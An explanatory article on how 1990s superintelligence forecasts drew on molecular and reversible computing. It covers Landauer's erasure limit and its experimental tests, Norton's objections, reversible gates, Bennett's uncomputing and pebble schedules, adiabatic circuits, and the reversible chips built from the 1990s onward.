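# Molecular, reversible and nanoscale computing in 1990s forecasts of superintelligence

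## Energy, size and the brain: what the forecasts measured

Molecular computing and reversible computing are proposals for computers that would be far smaller and use far less energy than ordinary silicon ones. A molecular computer would use single molecules, or parts a few nanometres across, as switches. A reversible computer would avoid erasing information, because erasing it releases heat. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, a handful of writers combined these proposals with estimates of the brain's computing power and concluded that a few cubic millimetres of well-arranged matter could do the computing of many brains on very little power. Some took this as a reason to expect superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

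Eric Drexler, an American engineer, popularised the idea of building things molecule by molecule and designed a mechanical computer with molecular parts. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist better known as a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, worked on molecular machines and on logic that wastes little energy. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computing a brain does and charted how quickly computers were approaching that level. Bostrom used estimates of this kind to argue that superhuman AI could arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century.

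### Operations per second

The forecasters compared brains with computers using a loose unit, operations per second, or "ops". Moravec counted in MIPS, millions of computer instructions per second, and in *Power and Presence* (1998) he put the whole brain at about 100 million MIPS, which is 10^14 instructions per second. Bostrom took that figure as the low end of a range and 10^17 as the high end. The forecasters regarded a machine within that range as having brain-scale computing power.

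MIPS (millions of instructions per second) is a loose unit, as Moravec's own example of Deep Blue shows. Deep Blue was the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. An ordinary computer would need 3 million MIPS to match the rate at which its special-purpose chips worked through chess moves, while its general-purpose part managed a thousand. Deep Blue's "power" therefore depends on the task. MIPS is also a loose measure for estimating energy use, because the physical limits on heat apply to elementary logic operations, and a single instruction, such as adding two 32-bit numbers, sets off more than a hundred of these inside the chip.

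### Why silicon looked like running out

By Bostrom's figures, the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 ops. Reaching the low end of the brain range would take a machine 67 times as fast, or about six doublings, and reaching the high end would take one 67,000 times as fast, or about sixteen doublings. Bostrom put Moore's law, the observed regular doubling of computer power, at one doubling every eighteen months, or perhaps every twelve on the latest data at the time. At those rates, six doublings would take six to nine years, and sixteen would take sixteen to twenty-four.

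But Bostrom also expected "present silicon technology" to reach its physical limit in about 2007, ten years later. If he was right, that technology could just about reach the bottom of the range, and a different one would be needed to go higher.

This did not much trouble Bostrom. Moore's law had already held through the replacement of relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and early integrated circuits, and he listed many candidates for the next step: finer lithography using extreme ultraviolet light or x-rays, chips with more layers, larger wafers, gallium arsenide in place of silicon, and more processors working in parallel. He mentioned molecular nanotechnology only in a footnote, as something to consider "in the longer term". He conceded that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. Longer-range forecasts would have to rest on what is physically feasible,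 and he pointed out that a feasibility study cannot show when something will happen.

Nobody could buy a molecular or reversible computer, so there were no sales figures to extrapolate. The case for these designs was an argument from physics that computers could go beyond the limits of silicon. Packing more switches into a given volume leaves less surface per switch for heat to escape through, so a very small and very powerful computer has to use very little energy on each step. The argument therefore depends on how little energy a step can use.

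### kT and the cost of erasing a bit

At any temperature above absolute zero, atoms and molecules move at random with a typical energy of kT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature, roughly 300 kelvin, kT is about 4.1 zeptojoules (1 zJ is 10^-21 joule). This is the natural unit of energy for a machine with molecular parts. If only one or two kT hold a part in position, heat motion will soon knock it loose.

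In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, linked kT to computing. His principle is easiest to follow in the simplest possible memory. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes this memory as a particle that can sit in either of two wells separated by a barrier. The left well means 0 and the right well means 1. If both are equally likely, the entropy of the memory, which measures how many states are open to it, is k ln 2. Resetting the memory to 0, by a procedure that works the same way whatever the memory held before, leaves only one possible state and reduces the entropy to zero.

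The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, at least on average. The surroundings must therefore gain at least the k ln 2 that the memory lost, and they gain it as heat:

heat released ≥ kT ln 2 ≈ 0.69 × 4.1 zJ ≈ 2.9 zJ per bit.

This minimum is the Landauer limit. It comes from merging two possible states into one, so that nobody can recover the earlier state from the later one, and ordinary logic does this constantly. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Given an output of 0, three different pairs of inputs could have produced it, and the gate keeps no record of which. (Logic that never merges states, known as reversible logic, escapes this argument altogether.)

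If each operation in a brain erased one bit at the limit of 2.9 zJ, 10^14 operations per second would use 0.29 microwatts, and 10^17 would use 0.29 milliwatts. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, about seventy thousand times the larger figure.

Assuming one erasure per operation understates the computer's power use, because a lot happens inside each instruction. If each operation erases a thousand bits instead, the range becomes 0.29 milliwatts to 0.29 watts. That is still far below what a brain uses, so the forecasters' excitement is understandable.

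The Landauer limit sets a minimum for the heat released by erasing information, but it doesn't describe how to build a computer that reaches that minimum. A real computer also has to move signals, hold its states steady against thermal motion and finish each step in a reasonable time, and running faster releases more heat. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) lists finite-time operation and erasure as separate sources of waste heat. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues, 2012) estimates that the silicon circuits of 2012 released about a thousand times the limit at each logic operation, and the two lines of arithmetic don't show how to remove that excess.

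### Testing the limit

Nobody tested Landauer's figure in a laboratory for fifty years because the amounts of heat are tiny. The test became practical only when physicists could calculate the heat from a particle's recorded path instead of measuring it directly.

Bérut and colleagues built a close physical version of the two-well memory. They held a glass bead two micrometres across in water with a laser, and switched the laser between two points 10,000 times a second to create two wells side by side. At full laser power the barrier between the wells was more than 8 kT high, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds, on average, to cross it by itself. To erase the bit, the team first dimmed the laser over one second until the barrier fell to 2.2 kT. They then moved the water cell with a small motor, so that the drag of the water pushed the bead with growing force toward the chosen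 well. They then stopped the push and raised the barrier again. A camera recorded the bead's position about 500 times a second.

Each run gave a different amount of heat because the water molecules knock the bead about unpredictably. In some runs the heat was below the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, or even negative. The principle applies to the average heat, which the team typically calculated from more than 600 cycles. When they pushed the bead quickly, the average was well above the limit. As they lengthened the cycle to tens of seconds, it fell and then levelled off at the limit, with the excess roughly inversely proportional to the cycle's duration. The experiment therefore supports the principle, but the team had to spend most of a minute erasing one bit to get near the limit.

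The experiment's weak point was reliability, as the bead ended in the correct well only about 95% of the time at best. In their longer 2015 account, Bérut and colleagues attributed this to the last step, when the push has stopped but the barrier is still low and the bead can slip back. Incomplete erasure can release less heat than complete erasure. By the group's formula, a procedure that works 90% of the time need release only about half of kT ln 2, so it is hard to determine from this experiment alone the exact minimum heat for complete erasure. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review of the field, traces the trouble to the team's limited control over the shape of the wells.

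Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, tackled this problem by replacing real wells with an apparatus that tracks the particle and applies corrective forces to imitate whatever wells the experimenter wants. Other groups have since used quite different hardware, and the reference list of *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) includes tests on nanomagnets, a single atom and superconducting circuits. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment directly relevant to the forecasts, in which charge moved slowly through a resistor without erasing any known information, and the energy lost was far below kT ln 2.

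### Norton's objections

John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, has been attacking this line of thought since the 1990s, and the bead experiment did not change his mind. In *All Shook Up*, Norton (2013) replied that the team had measured the heat given off when a gas of a single particle is squeezed into half its space. Nobody had doubted that result. Lowering the barrier lets the bead wander through both wells, and this uncontrolled expansion creates k ln 2 of entropy, which the later push only turns into heat. Norton sees no proof that every erasure has to begin with such a wasteful step. He adds that the experimenters left out the entropy created by the lasers and the motor, which must have been far greater than what they recorded for the bead.

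Norton's deeper objection concerns the entropy of the memory itself. A bead behind a high barrier stays in one well, so saying that it has a 50% chance of being in either describes somebody's ignorance. In *Too Good to Be True*, Norton (2026) calls such probabilities static and contrasts them with the dynamic probabilities of a system that wanders among its states. He argues that only dynamic probabilities bring a thermodynamic entropy with them, and that Landauer's argument treats static probabilities as if they were dynamic. He also finds the standard derivations circular, since they assume the second law or an equivalent and then present the result as a discovery about information.

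The circularity charge seems to me the least damaging for anyone doing engineering sums.

A limit that follows from the second law of thermodynamics is as secure as that law, which no computer designer was planning to violate. *Landauer Defended* (Ladyman and Robertson, 2013) argues that Landauer's limit has this link to the second law, because a machine that could erase bits while dissipating less energy than the limit could be used to violate the law.

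Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, goes further and derives both the second law, in a statistical form, and Landauer's principle from statistical mechanics. (Norton would say that the standard assumptions about heat baths in such a proof already amount to the second law.) Myrvold's version of the principle is also more exact than the usual slogan. If two starting states end up as one, and d1 and d2 are the entropy produced in each case, in units of k, then e^(-d1) + e^(-d2) cannot exceed 1. A designer may reduce one of them to, say, 0.1, but the other is then at least 2.35, and the average of the two never drops below ln 2.

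Frank and Shukla (2021), in *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing*, give a different answer on the static probabilities. A bit that a computer has calculated is correlated with the data it came from. If heat scrambles that bit alone, the correlation is permanently lost, so total entropy rises. They attribute much of the dispute to a failure to distinguish this loss from the transfer of entropy from one place to another, which can be reversible.

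The objection Norton considers most serious concerns thermal fluctuations. Molecular parts shake, so a step that is nearly in balance is about as likely to run backwards as forwards. Driving the step to completion creates entropy equal to k times the logarithm of the odds of success. Odds of 20 to 1 require about 3k, more than four times Landauer's k ln 2. The total depends on how many steps have to finish one after another, whatever logic they carry out. Myrvold, by contrast, holds that fluctuations are no obstacle and that the average dissipation can be made as small as one likes, given enough time.

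The two positions are compatible. Myrvold and Norton explain in a joint note, *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"* (2023), that Myrvold's analysis leaves out the machinery that drives the changes, while Norton's includes it. The wider dispute continues. In *Maxwell's Demon*, Kastner (2025) rejects the usual argument from erasure and tries to ground Landauer's principle in quantum uncertainty instead.

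Norton's minimum entropy per step rises with the reliability required. Odds of 20 to 1 that a step succeeds would be useless in a computer taking 10^17 steps a second, the top of the brain range. If only one step in 10^20 may fail, which at that speed means one failure about every seventeen minutes, each step must create 46k of entropy, or about 190 zJ of heat. The computer would then need 19 milliwatts, still about a thousandth of what a brain uses. This extra heat would not upset the forecasts' calculations for a machine that erases bits as it goes. It is a bigger problem for reversible logic, because Norton's minimum applies to every completed step, including those that erase nothing.

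## How reversible logic avoids the heat of erasing bits

Reversible logic avoids Landauer's limit because it never merges two states into one. It is less obvious that such a computer could do anything useful. Any machine can avoid erasing by storing whatever it would otherwise throw away, but eventually its memory fills up and it has to erase. Michael Frank recounts in *Back to the Future* (2018), his case for taking up reversible computing again, that Landauer himself at first thought storing the data only delayed the erasure.

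### Gates that lose nothing

Suppose an AND gate keeps only its output. If the four possible input pairs are equally likely, the inputs carry two bits of information. The output is 0 three-quarters of the time, so it carries only 0.81 bits. Erasing the other 1.19 bits releases at least 3.4 zJ of heat at room temperature.

The Toffoli gate performs logic without erasing bits. In *Reversible Computing*, an MIT report, Toffoli built a theory of computing entirely from invertible parts and concluded that, ideally, such circuits need not dissipate any power internally. His gate has three inputs, a, b and c. It passes a and b through unchanged and flips c if a and b are both 1.

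| a, b, c in | a, b, c out |
|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 |

No two rows share an output, so the output always identifies the input. Passing the output through the gate again restores the input. With c set to 0, the third output is a AND b. With c set to 1, it is the opposite, a NAND b, and NAND gates are enough to build any logic circuit. The drawback is that the gate also outputs a and b, which have to be kept somewhere.

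The Fredkin gate, named after Toffoli's colleague Edward Fredkin, swaps two of its inputs when the third is 1 and otherwise leaves them unchanged. It never changes the number of 1s, which suited the idealised hardware the two men had in mind, such as colliding rigid balls or inductors passing packets of charge between capacitors.

Frank thinks these special gates have misled people about ordinary ones. An OR gate on a real chip does not use up its inputs. If its output wire is certain to hold a 0 beforehand, the four possible starting states lead to four different end states, so the gate loses no information. An ordinary chip loses information because each new result overwrites the old one on the output wire. A designer can therefore keep AND and OR, but has to find a way to return every output wire to 0 without erasing information.

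### Compute, copy, uncompute

Charles Bennett, a younger colleague of Landauer's at IBM, found a way to compute without the heat of erasing bits. In *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973), he described the method for a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape one square at a time. His version has three tapes, one for working, one for a history of the machine's steps and one for the answer.

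1. The machine runs the program on the working tape. At each step it also notes on the history tape which rule it has just applied, so that every state determines the one before.
2. It copies the answer onto the blank output tape.
3. It runs the program backwards, reversing the rules one at a time and blanking each history entry as it goes.

The machine ends up with the original input, the answer and a blank history tape. Blanking the history loses no information because, once the machine has gone back a step, its state determines what the entry for that step was. The copying in step 2 is reversible for much the same reason, provided the output tape starts blank. The copy is needed because the backward run turns the original answer back into the input.

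Running a program of n steps this way takes about 2n steps and n entries of history. The doubled number of steps is tolerable, but the history soon becomes enormous, so Bennett proposed cutting a long job into segments. The machine computes a segment, saves its state, uncomputes the segment's history and reuses the tape for the next one. At the end it uncomputes the saved states the same way. For a job of a million steps on a machine with 100 squares of working memory, the best choice is 100 segments of 10,000 steps. That needs 20,000 squares of temporary storage instead of a million, but the machine performs every step twice forwards and twice backwards.

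In 1989 Bennett extended this to segments within segments. Computer scientists study the scheme as a game with pebbles on a line, where a pebble on position 3 represents a saved copy of the computer's state after step 3. A player may place or remove a pebble only if the position just before it has one, because computing or uncomputing a state requires its predecessor. The input, at position 0, is always available.

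In a four-step job, a player with four pebbles places them on steps 1, 2, 3 and 4, then removes those on 3, 2 and 1, which takes seven moves. A player with only three pebbles has to place and remove a pebble on step 1 twice: place 1, place 2, remove 1, place 3, place 4, remove 3, place 1 again, remove 2, remove 1. That takes nine moves, so using one fewer pebble adds two moves.

The gap widens quickly. Thumann and Soloveichik give the general formula for Bennett's construction. If each level has k segments and there are h levels, the computer covers k^h steps with (2k − 1)^h moves and h(k − 1) + 1 saved states. For a job of 1,024 steps the choices include these:

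| Segments per level | Levels | Saved states | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 | 2,047 |
| 32 | 2 | 63 | 3,969 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 16,807 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 59,049 |

The top row is the plain 1973 procedure, and the row below is the version with one layer of segments. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* describes the 1989 result as saving a lot of time for slightly more memory. Compared with the 1973 procedure, however, the 1989 result uses less memory and takes more time.

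At the bottom of the table, each additional saved state doubles the length of job the computer can handle and triples the work. Frank and Knight (1997), in *Ultimate Theoretical Models of Nanocomputers*, calculated that a job that takes an ordinary 100-MIPS processor one minute would take a comparable reversible processor about a year. One minute at 100 MIPS is 6 billion instructions, and for a job of that length the scheme multiplies the work by about 525,000, almost exactly the number of minutes in a year.

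There is also little room for a cleverer schedule of the same kind. *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games* proves that Bennett's scheme gets the furthest for a given amount of extra memory. The number of moves can be reduced slightly, and mathematicians are still working on the details, as in *The Exact Growth Rate of Space-Optimal Reversible Pebbling on Chains* (2026), which comes with a computer-checked version that an AI agent wrote from the manuscript.

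### Moving charge slowly

Reversible logic does not reduce the energy lost to friction, electrical resistance and other causes in the hardware. To reduce these losses, Bennett's 1973 paper suggested a computer made of a chain of chemical reactions. Each reaction can run in either direction, and a small amount of energy per step, ε, makes the chain drift forwards. If ε is well below kT, the reactions run at ε/kT times their maximum speed, so an ε of 0.01 kT gives one per cent of full speed. Bennett's example from nature was RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA.

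Norton's objection about thermal fluctuations has less force against Bennett's chemical machine. His minimum applies when each step has to finish before the next begins, but Bennett's machine can move back and forth along its chain of steps, and only the last step has to be kept from reversing. With a driving energy of 0.01 kT, an extra 5.7 kT on the last step gives a 95% chance of finding the machine in its final state.

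Electronic circuits can make a similar trade between energy and speed. A wire on a chip represents a 1 by holding electric charge, and its capacitance, C, determines how much charge it takes to reach the supply voltage, V. To charge the wire, an ordinary gate connects it straight to the supply, which delivers CV² of energy. Half is stored on the wire and half turns to heat in the transistor. When the wire returns to 0, the gate connects it to ground and the stored half turns to heat as well. Thornton (2026) points out in *RENESIS* that the loss on charging is ½CV² whatever the transistor's resistance. A gentler input signal does not reduce it either.

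Adiabatic switching replaces the steady supply with one whose voltage rises gradually. If the rise takes a time t, the current is about CV/t. A current I through a resistance R produces heat at a rate of I²R, so over the whole rise the loss is

(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV².

This holds when t is much longer than RC, the time the wire would naturally take to charge. Afterwards, the supply voltage falls just as gradually, and the charge flows back into the supply.

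The best chip process that Frank and Knight considered in 1997 had a resistance of about 10,000 ohms, a capacitance of 60 femtofarads and a 1-volt supply. RC is then 0.6 nanoseconds, and ordinary charging wastes 30 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a million zeptojoules). Spreading the charging over 60 nanoseconds reduces this to 0.6 femtojoules, a fiftyfold saving. But that is about 200,000 times the Landauer limit and thousands of times Norton's minimum for a very reliable step, so neither limit matters in practice for this circuit.

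According to Thornton, an adiabatic circuit needs reversible logic because erasing a bit in it dissipates far more than kT ln 2. To recover the charge from a wire, the circuit has to connect it to a supply at the same voltage and then lower that voltage gradually. If the wire might be at either 0 or V, and nothing else in the circuit records which, no single connection suits both cases. Connecting a charged wire to a supply at 0 causes a sudden discharge, which wastes the energy as in an ordinary chip. Thornton puts ordinary switching energy at about a million times the Landauer limit, so reversible logic becomes worthwhile long before chips approach that limit.

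Frank's adiabatic OR gate is an example of uncomputing in a circuit. The inputs settle first and open or close a set of switches. A drive signal then rises slowly, and the output wire rises with it if either input is 1. After later gates have used the result, the drive signal can fall again, recovering the charge from the output wire. The inputs may change only after this.

### Half the speed, a quarter of the power

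Doubling t in the adiabatic formula halves the energy lost in each operation. The chip also performs half as many operations per second, so its power consumption falls to a quarter.

Popular accounts sometimes confuse power with the energy needed for a calculation. In *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis* (von Hippel, 2025), Hannah Earley, co-founder of a company developing reversible chips, says that halving the clock speed has "reduced your energy by a factor of four". That is true of the power, or the energy used in an hour, but a given calculation takes twice as long and so needs half the energy it did before. Von Hippel then correctly infers that twice as many chips would match the original speed for half the power bill. If one chip uses 100 watts at full speed, it uses 25 watts at half speed, and two chips at half speed do the original amount of work on 50 watts.

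Ten chips running at a tenth of the speed would use 10 watts in total. Ordinary chips at a fixed voltage would save no power this way, because they waste the same energy on each operation however slowly they run.

But the buyer has to pay for the second chip. Doubling the hardware halves the energy bill, so it saves money only if a chip's lifetime electricity costs more than twice as much as the chip. This favours reversible computing if hardware is very cheap, as the nanotechnologists of the 1990s expected it to become. An energy figure for an adiabatic circuit is also of little use to a buyer without the speed, since Thornton warns that any such circuit looks better if its designer slows it down.

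### Designs from the 1990s

Merkle's *Reversible electronic logic using switches* (1993) starts from the heat that densely packed gates produce. Frank and Knight cite his calculation that a packet of 100 electrons passing reversibly through a very small transistor would lose about 3 zJ, roughly the Landauer limit, at a billion operations a second, and less at lower speeds.

J. Storrs Hall contributed a practical way to arrange the gates, called a retractile cascade. As Freitas (1999) explains in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, each layer of gates takes its inputs from the layer before and holds its results until the last layer has finished. The circuit then copies the final answer to a register and retracts the layers in reverse order, back to the original inputs. This is Bennett's procedure in hardware, with the wires serving as the history.

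In a retractile design, only the output register ever needs erasing. According to Freitas's account of Hall's figures, a conventional design erases between 0.1 and 1 bit per gate in each cycle, while a retractile one might average less than one ten-thousandth of a bit. At the Landauer limit, that would be under 0.0003 zJ per gate. Hall's first rule for designers was to erase as few bits as possible. Almost all the remaining heat would then come from operations that erase nothing, so his second rule was to eliminate the losses in those operations.

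The early layers of a retractile cascade sit idle, holding their results, while the later ones work. A pipelined circuit keeps every layer busy by feeding in new data as soon as the previous data have moved on. According to *Design Automation for Adiabatic Circuits* (2018), a retractile design saves gates, while a pipelined one needs fewer separate clock signals. Saed Younis and Thomas Knight at MIT worked out a pipelined adiabatic design in 1993. Frank, Brocato and colleagues, in *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (2020), describe it as the first fully adiabatic CMOS logic that could do general computing. They consider earlier proposals, including Merkle's and Hall's, incomplete because each either had some avoidable loss or did not show how to carry results forward from one operation to the next. However, *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic,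 Languages, and Circuits* (2023) credits Hall with inspiring the improved version that Younis and Knight published in 1994.

Frank and Knight's 1997 paper is the closest of these to the superintelligence forecasts, because it is about how much computing fits into a given space when heat is the limit. If every operation produces a fixed amount of heat, operations per second can grow only with the machine's surface area, which is proportional to d² for a machine of width d. Beyond some thickness, making the machine thicker therefore doesn't let it do more operations per second.

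In a reversible machine, slower operations produce less heat. The number of devices grows as d³, where d is the machine's width, and each device produces heat in proportion to the square of its speed. The surface that sheds this heat grows only as d², so each device's speed must fall as 1/√d. Total output is the number of devices times their speed, so it grows as d^2.5. A reversible machine 100 times as wide can do 100,000 times as much work per second, compared with 10,000 times for an irreversible one.

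They then calculated that, with ordinary cooling of 100 watts per square centimetre, a stack of about 200 layers of reversible CMOS, 0.21 millimetres thick, would match the best conventional CMOS of the day. Each device would run at roughly 170 MHz. To match an ideal irreversible computer that had far better cooling and released only the Landauer minimum of heat for each bit it erased, the stack would have to be about four times as thick as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. They note that it would collapse under its own gravity. Reversible machines made of molecular parts would need a thickness of only microns or millimetres, but those figures rest on calculated losses for devices that nobody had made.

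The comparison also counts raw operations. Frank and Knight showed that reversible computing has a clear advantage for simulating reversible three-dimensional physical systems. For other problems, they did not know whether the extra storage and uncomputing would cancel the gain. The storage matters particularly in a dense computer because the record of earlier steps takes up room that could hold more processors.

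### What reversibility costs

An adiabatic circuit needs more parts than an ordinary one. Most designs carry each signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors, and the 2020 design by Frank and colleagues uses four wires per signal. Thornton replies that the number of transistors is a poor guide to energy use. The loss depends on how much charge the circuit moves, and a version with more gates can sometimes move less. The extra parts could still make the circuit more expensive. Frank and colleagues answer this objection by pointing to the falling cost of each device and to chips with many layers, and they conclude that reversible computing "ultimately" must win. Their conclusion is a forecast about manufacturing that the physics does not guarantee.

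The best way to deal with stored intermediate results is to write reversible algorithms from the start instead of converting ordinary programs. Frank and Knight wanted programmers to do this, and their group designed a language for it. The group used the language to simulate an electron's wave function according to Schrödinger's equation. The program ran at a constant speed on a simulated reversible processor and accumulated no unwanted data. However, such a physical simulation is an unusually favourable case because the underlying laws are themselves reversible.

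Slow clocks are a more serious drawback. Defenders propose to compensate through parallelism, using many slow chips in place of a few fast ones. This works for jobs that divide into independent pieces, but not for a long chain of steps in which each needs the result of the last. Thornton doubts that adiabatic logic will ever suit a general-purpose processor and recommends it for repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy. Frank, an advocate, concedes that adiabatic CMOS is "arguably too slow" to offer much overall benefit in the near term, and looks to faster devices such as superconducting circuits.

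Leakage sets a limit to how far slowing down can help. Transistors let a little current through even when they are off, and the longer an operation takes, the more energy escapes this way. Thornton writes the total loss as

E(t) = (RC/t) × CV² + a fixed residue + (leakage power) × t.

As t increases, the first term shrinks and the last one grows. The total is smallest when the two are equal, and slowing the circuit further increases it. The defenders propose making transistors that leak less, but the minimum sum of the two variable terms falls only with the square root of the leakage. Cutting leakage a hundredfold lowers that sum tenfold at best, and only if the circuit also runs ten times more slowly. Even so, there is much room for improvement. In simulations, Frank and a student reduced the loss in one adiabatic design to about 1 electron-volt (160 zJ) per transistor per cycle, which is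 a hundred-thousandth of the signal energy in the technology they were modelling and about 56 times the Landauer limit.

The last source of energy loss is the power supply, which lies outside the logic. Its voltage rises and falls, and it has to take charge back from the logic and reuse it. If it loses 1% of that energy in each cycle, the whole system can cut its energy use by a factor of at most about 100, however good the logic is. The remedy is a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth, but Frank lists oscillators of sufficient quality among the unsolved engineering problems. A simpler set of clock signals would help, and the 2020 design needs 8, compared with 30 for an earlier one. Thornton counts only the charge the logic draws and leaves out the generator, so savings calculated this way are upper bounds for a complete computer.

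### When erasing is cheaper

Every reversible operation run at a finite speed wastes some energy, so uncomputing a result is worthwhile only if it wastes less than erasing it. Thumann and Soloveichik turned this comparison into an exact calculation in October 2026. They added a third move to the pebble game, which erases a pebble wherever it stands. An erasure uses λ times as much energy as a reversible move, and the task is to find the schedule that uses the least energy for a given number of pebbles.

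If λ is below 1, the computer should erase everything. If λ is above 1, the best schedule for a long job is to repeatedly compute a block of steps, uncompute the intermediate results, and erase the one saved state left over from the previous block. The more heat erasure produces, the longer the block should be, up to a limit set by the memory.

Suppose that an erasure uses five times as much energy as a reversible move, and that the computer can hold eight saved states. If a reversible move uses one unit of energy, erasing at every step uses 6 units per step. The best schedule uses blocks of seven steps, each with 13 reversible moves and one erasure, for a total of 18 units per block, or about 2.6 per step. Bennett's fully reversible schedule, which never erases, would take 2,187 moves to cover 128 steps. That is about 17 units per step, nearly three times as much as erasing at every step.

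A ratio of five is plausible. In an adiabatic circuit, erasing a bit wastes about CV² of energy, and a gentle transition wastes (RC/t) × CV². With the 60-nanosecond charging time used earlier, erasing a bit wastes 100 times as much as a gentle transition on a single wire. But recomputing a saved state takes many gate operations for each bit in it, and at twenty operations per bit the ratio would fall to five.

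Slower operation raises the ratio and favours reversibility. In the limit of very slow operation, reversible moves dissipate no energy, and only the occasional erasure does. Each extra saved state then halves the minimum energy per step, because it doubles the longest possible block. The model omits the energy needed to store the saved states, move data and run the clock. Including it would weaken the case for the long, slow, memory-intensive schedules that look best in the model. Nobody has yet established the least energy that a reversible operation must waste at a given speed, although Frank and Shukla have outlined a research programme to find it.

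Thumann and Soloveichik also consider a job with a deadline. If uncomputing doubles the number of moves, each move has to take half as long and therefore wastes twice as much energy, so the total waste from the reversible moves quadruples. Bringing that waste back down would require four times the hardware, which works only if the job can run in parallel.

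## Reversible chips that were built and what they saved

In 1984 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, recommended reversible logic as a way to reduce the energy use of chips, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, later paid for a test chip. Engineers have been building adiabatic chips since the 1990s, and DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen programmes that have made them. Many of the chips worked as expected, but no programme reached the complexity needed for a commercial product.

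### The MIT chips of the 1990s

In the charge-recovery logic that Younis and Knight developed at MIT, every wire and both supply rails start at half the full voltage. One rail then slowly rises to full voltage while the other falls to zero, and each output wire follows the rail its gate connects it to. After later gates have used the result, the wires return to half voltage and the charge flows back into the supply. Switches close only when there is no voltage across them, which prevents sudden discharges.

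The MIT group used this logic for Pendulum, a small processor that could run its programs backwards. An ordinary processor constantly overwrites its registers, the small stores that hold the numbers it is working on. Pendulum's instructions changed a register only in ways that a later instruction could undo, such as adding another register to it, and they swapped data with memory instead of overwriting it. Each jump had to land on an instruction that identified where the jump came from, so that the processor could retrace it.

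Michael Frank, then a graduate student in the group, made another of the chips. A biographical note in his *Nanocomputer Systems Engineering* describes it as the first universal computer chip to rely entirely on thermodynamically reversible principles. A universal chip can in principle carry out any computation.

It is much less clear how much energy these chips saved. *Startup working on 'reversible computing' chip for AI* (Kahn, 2025) describes them as working prototypes in ordinary CMOS but gives no figure, and it notes that extra components and longer circuit paths can erode the savings. In *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Frank told Science News that a chip cannot reuse a meaningful amount of energy if it has only reversible logic or only a power supply that takes charge back. By his account, no chip contained both until 2025. According to DeBenedictis, most of the earlier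 test chips relied on inductors outside the chip. The MIT chips therefore showed that reversible logic works in silicon, but they are poor evidence that a complete reversible computer would use less electricity.

### Frank's projection for mid-century

In 2003 Frank projected that by mid-century, if not earlier, reversible nanocomputers would be "thousands of times more cost-effective" than the ordinary computers of that time for most demanding general-purpose work. He defined a nanocomputer as a machine with logic devices less than about 32 nanometres apart.

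Frank argued that ordinary computers would stop improving. The energy needed to switch a transistor was falling, and when he extended the chip industry's 1999 roadmap, the trend reached the Landauer limit soon after 2035. Logic that erases its results could not go below that limit. Clock speeds would also stop rising, because quantum mechanics limits how fast a system at a given temperature can change its state. For binary logic at room temperature, Frank put the maximum at about 8.7 trillion cycles a second, less than 3,000 times the 3 GHz of 2003 processors. Devices could not shrink much further either, since ordinary matter can store at most a few bits per atom.

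After that, the only way to fit more computing into a given space would be to stack more layers of devices. Frank and Knight had argued in 1997 that heat limits such a stack much less if its logic is reversible. Reversible logic has no known upper limit on how much computing it can do per joule of heat, so it could keep improving when ordinary logic could not.

The "thousands" came from a model in which Frank chose the properties of the devices and the algorithms together to get the most computing for the money. He acknowledged that only designing and testing particular devices would show how low their losses could go. The candidates included electron spins, carbon nanotubes and semiconductor nanowires. He expected devices would eventually have to become slightly larger again to reduce leakage.

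The projected date is still well ahead, but the trend behind it has not held up well. Thornton calculates that switching one gate takes about 720,000 times the Landauer limit in a 45-nanometre process and about 230,000 times in a 28-nanometre one. Heat stopped clock speeds from rising after about 2005, as Kahn notes, but chips were still far above the limit then. Ordinary logic can still improve a lot before the erasure limit in Frank's argument would stop it.

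### Why the work stayed small

For a long time, chip companies had little reason to try reversible logic. Kahn reports that the energy needed for a given computation was halving every 1.6 years as transistors shrank. At that rate, a reversible chip that took four years to develop would have competed with ordinary chips that had become 5.7 times as efficient. Neal Anderson, an engineer at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told Kahn that the improvement "was coming for free" with denser chips.

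Designers also lacked software to automate their work. Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014), in *Adiabatic CMOS*, named the complexity of energy-recovery systems and the lack of automated design tools as the main burdens. Thornton found in 2026 that most adiabatic circuits were still laid out by hand. An engineer designing an ordinary chip can describe what it should do and let software choose and place millions of gates. Without such software, a team can make an adder but will struggle to make a commercially viable processor.

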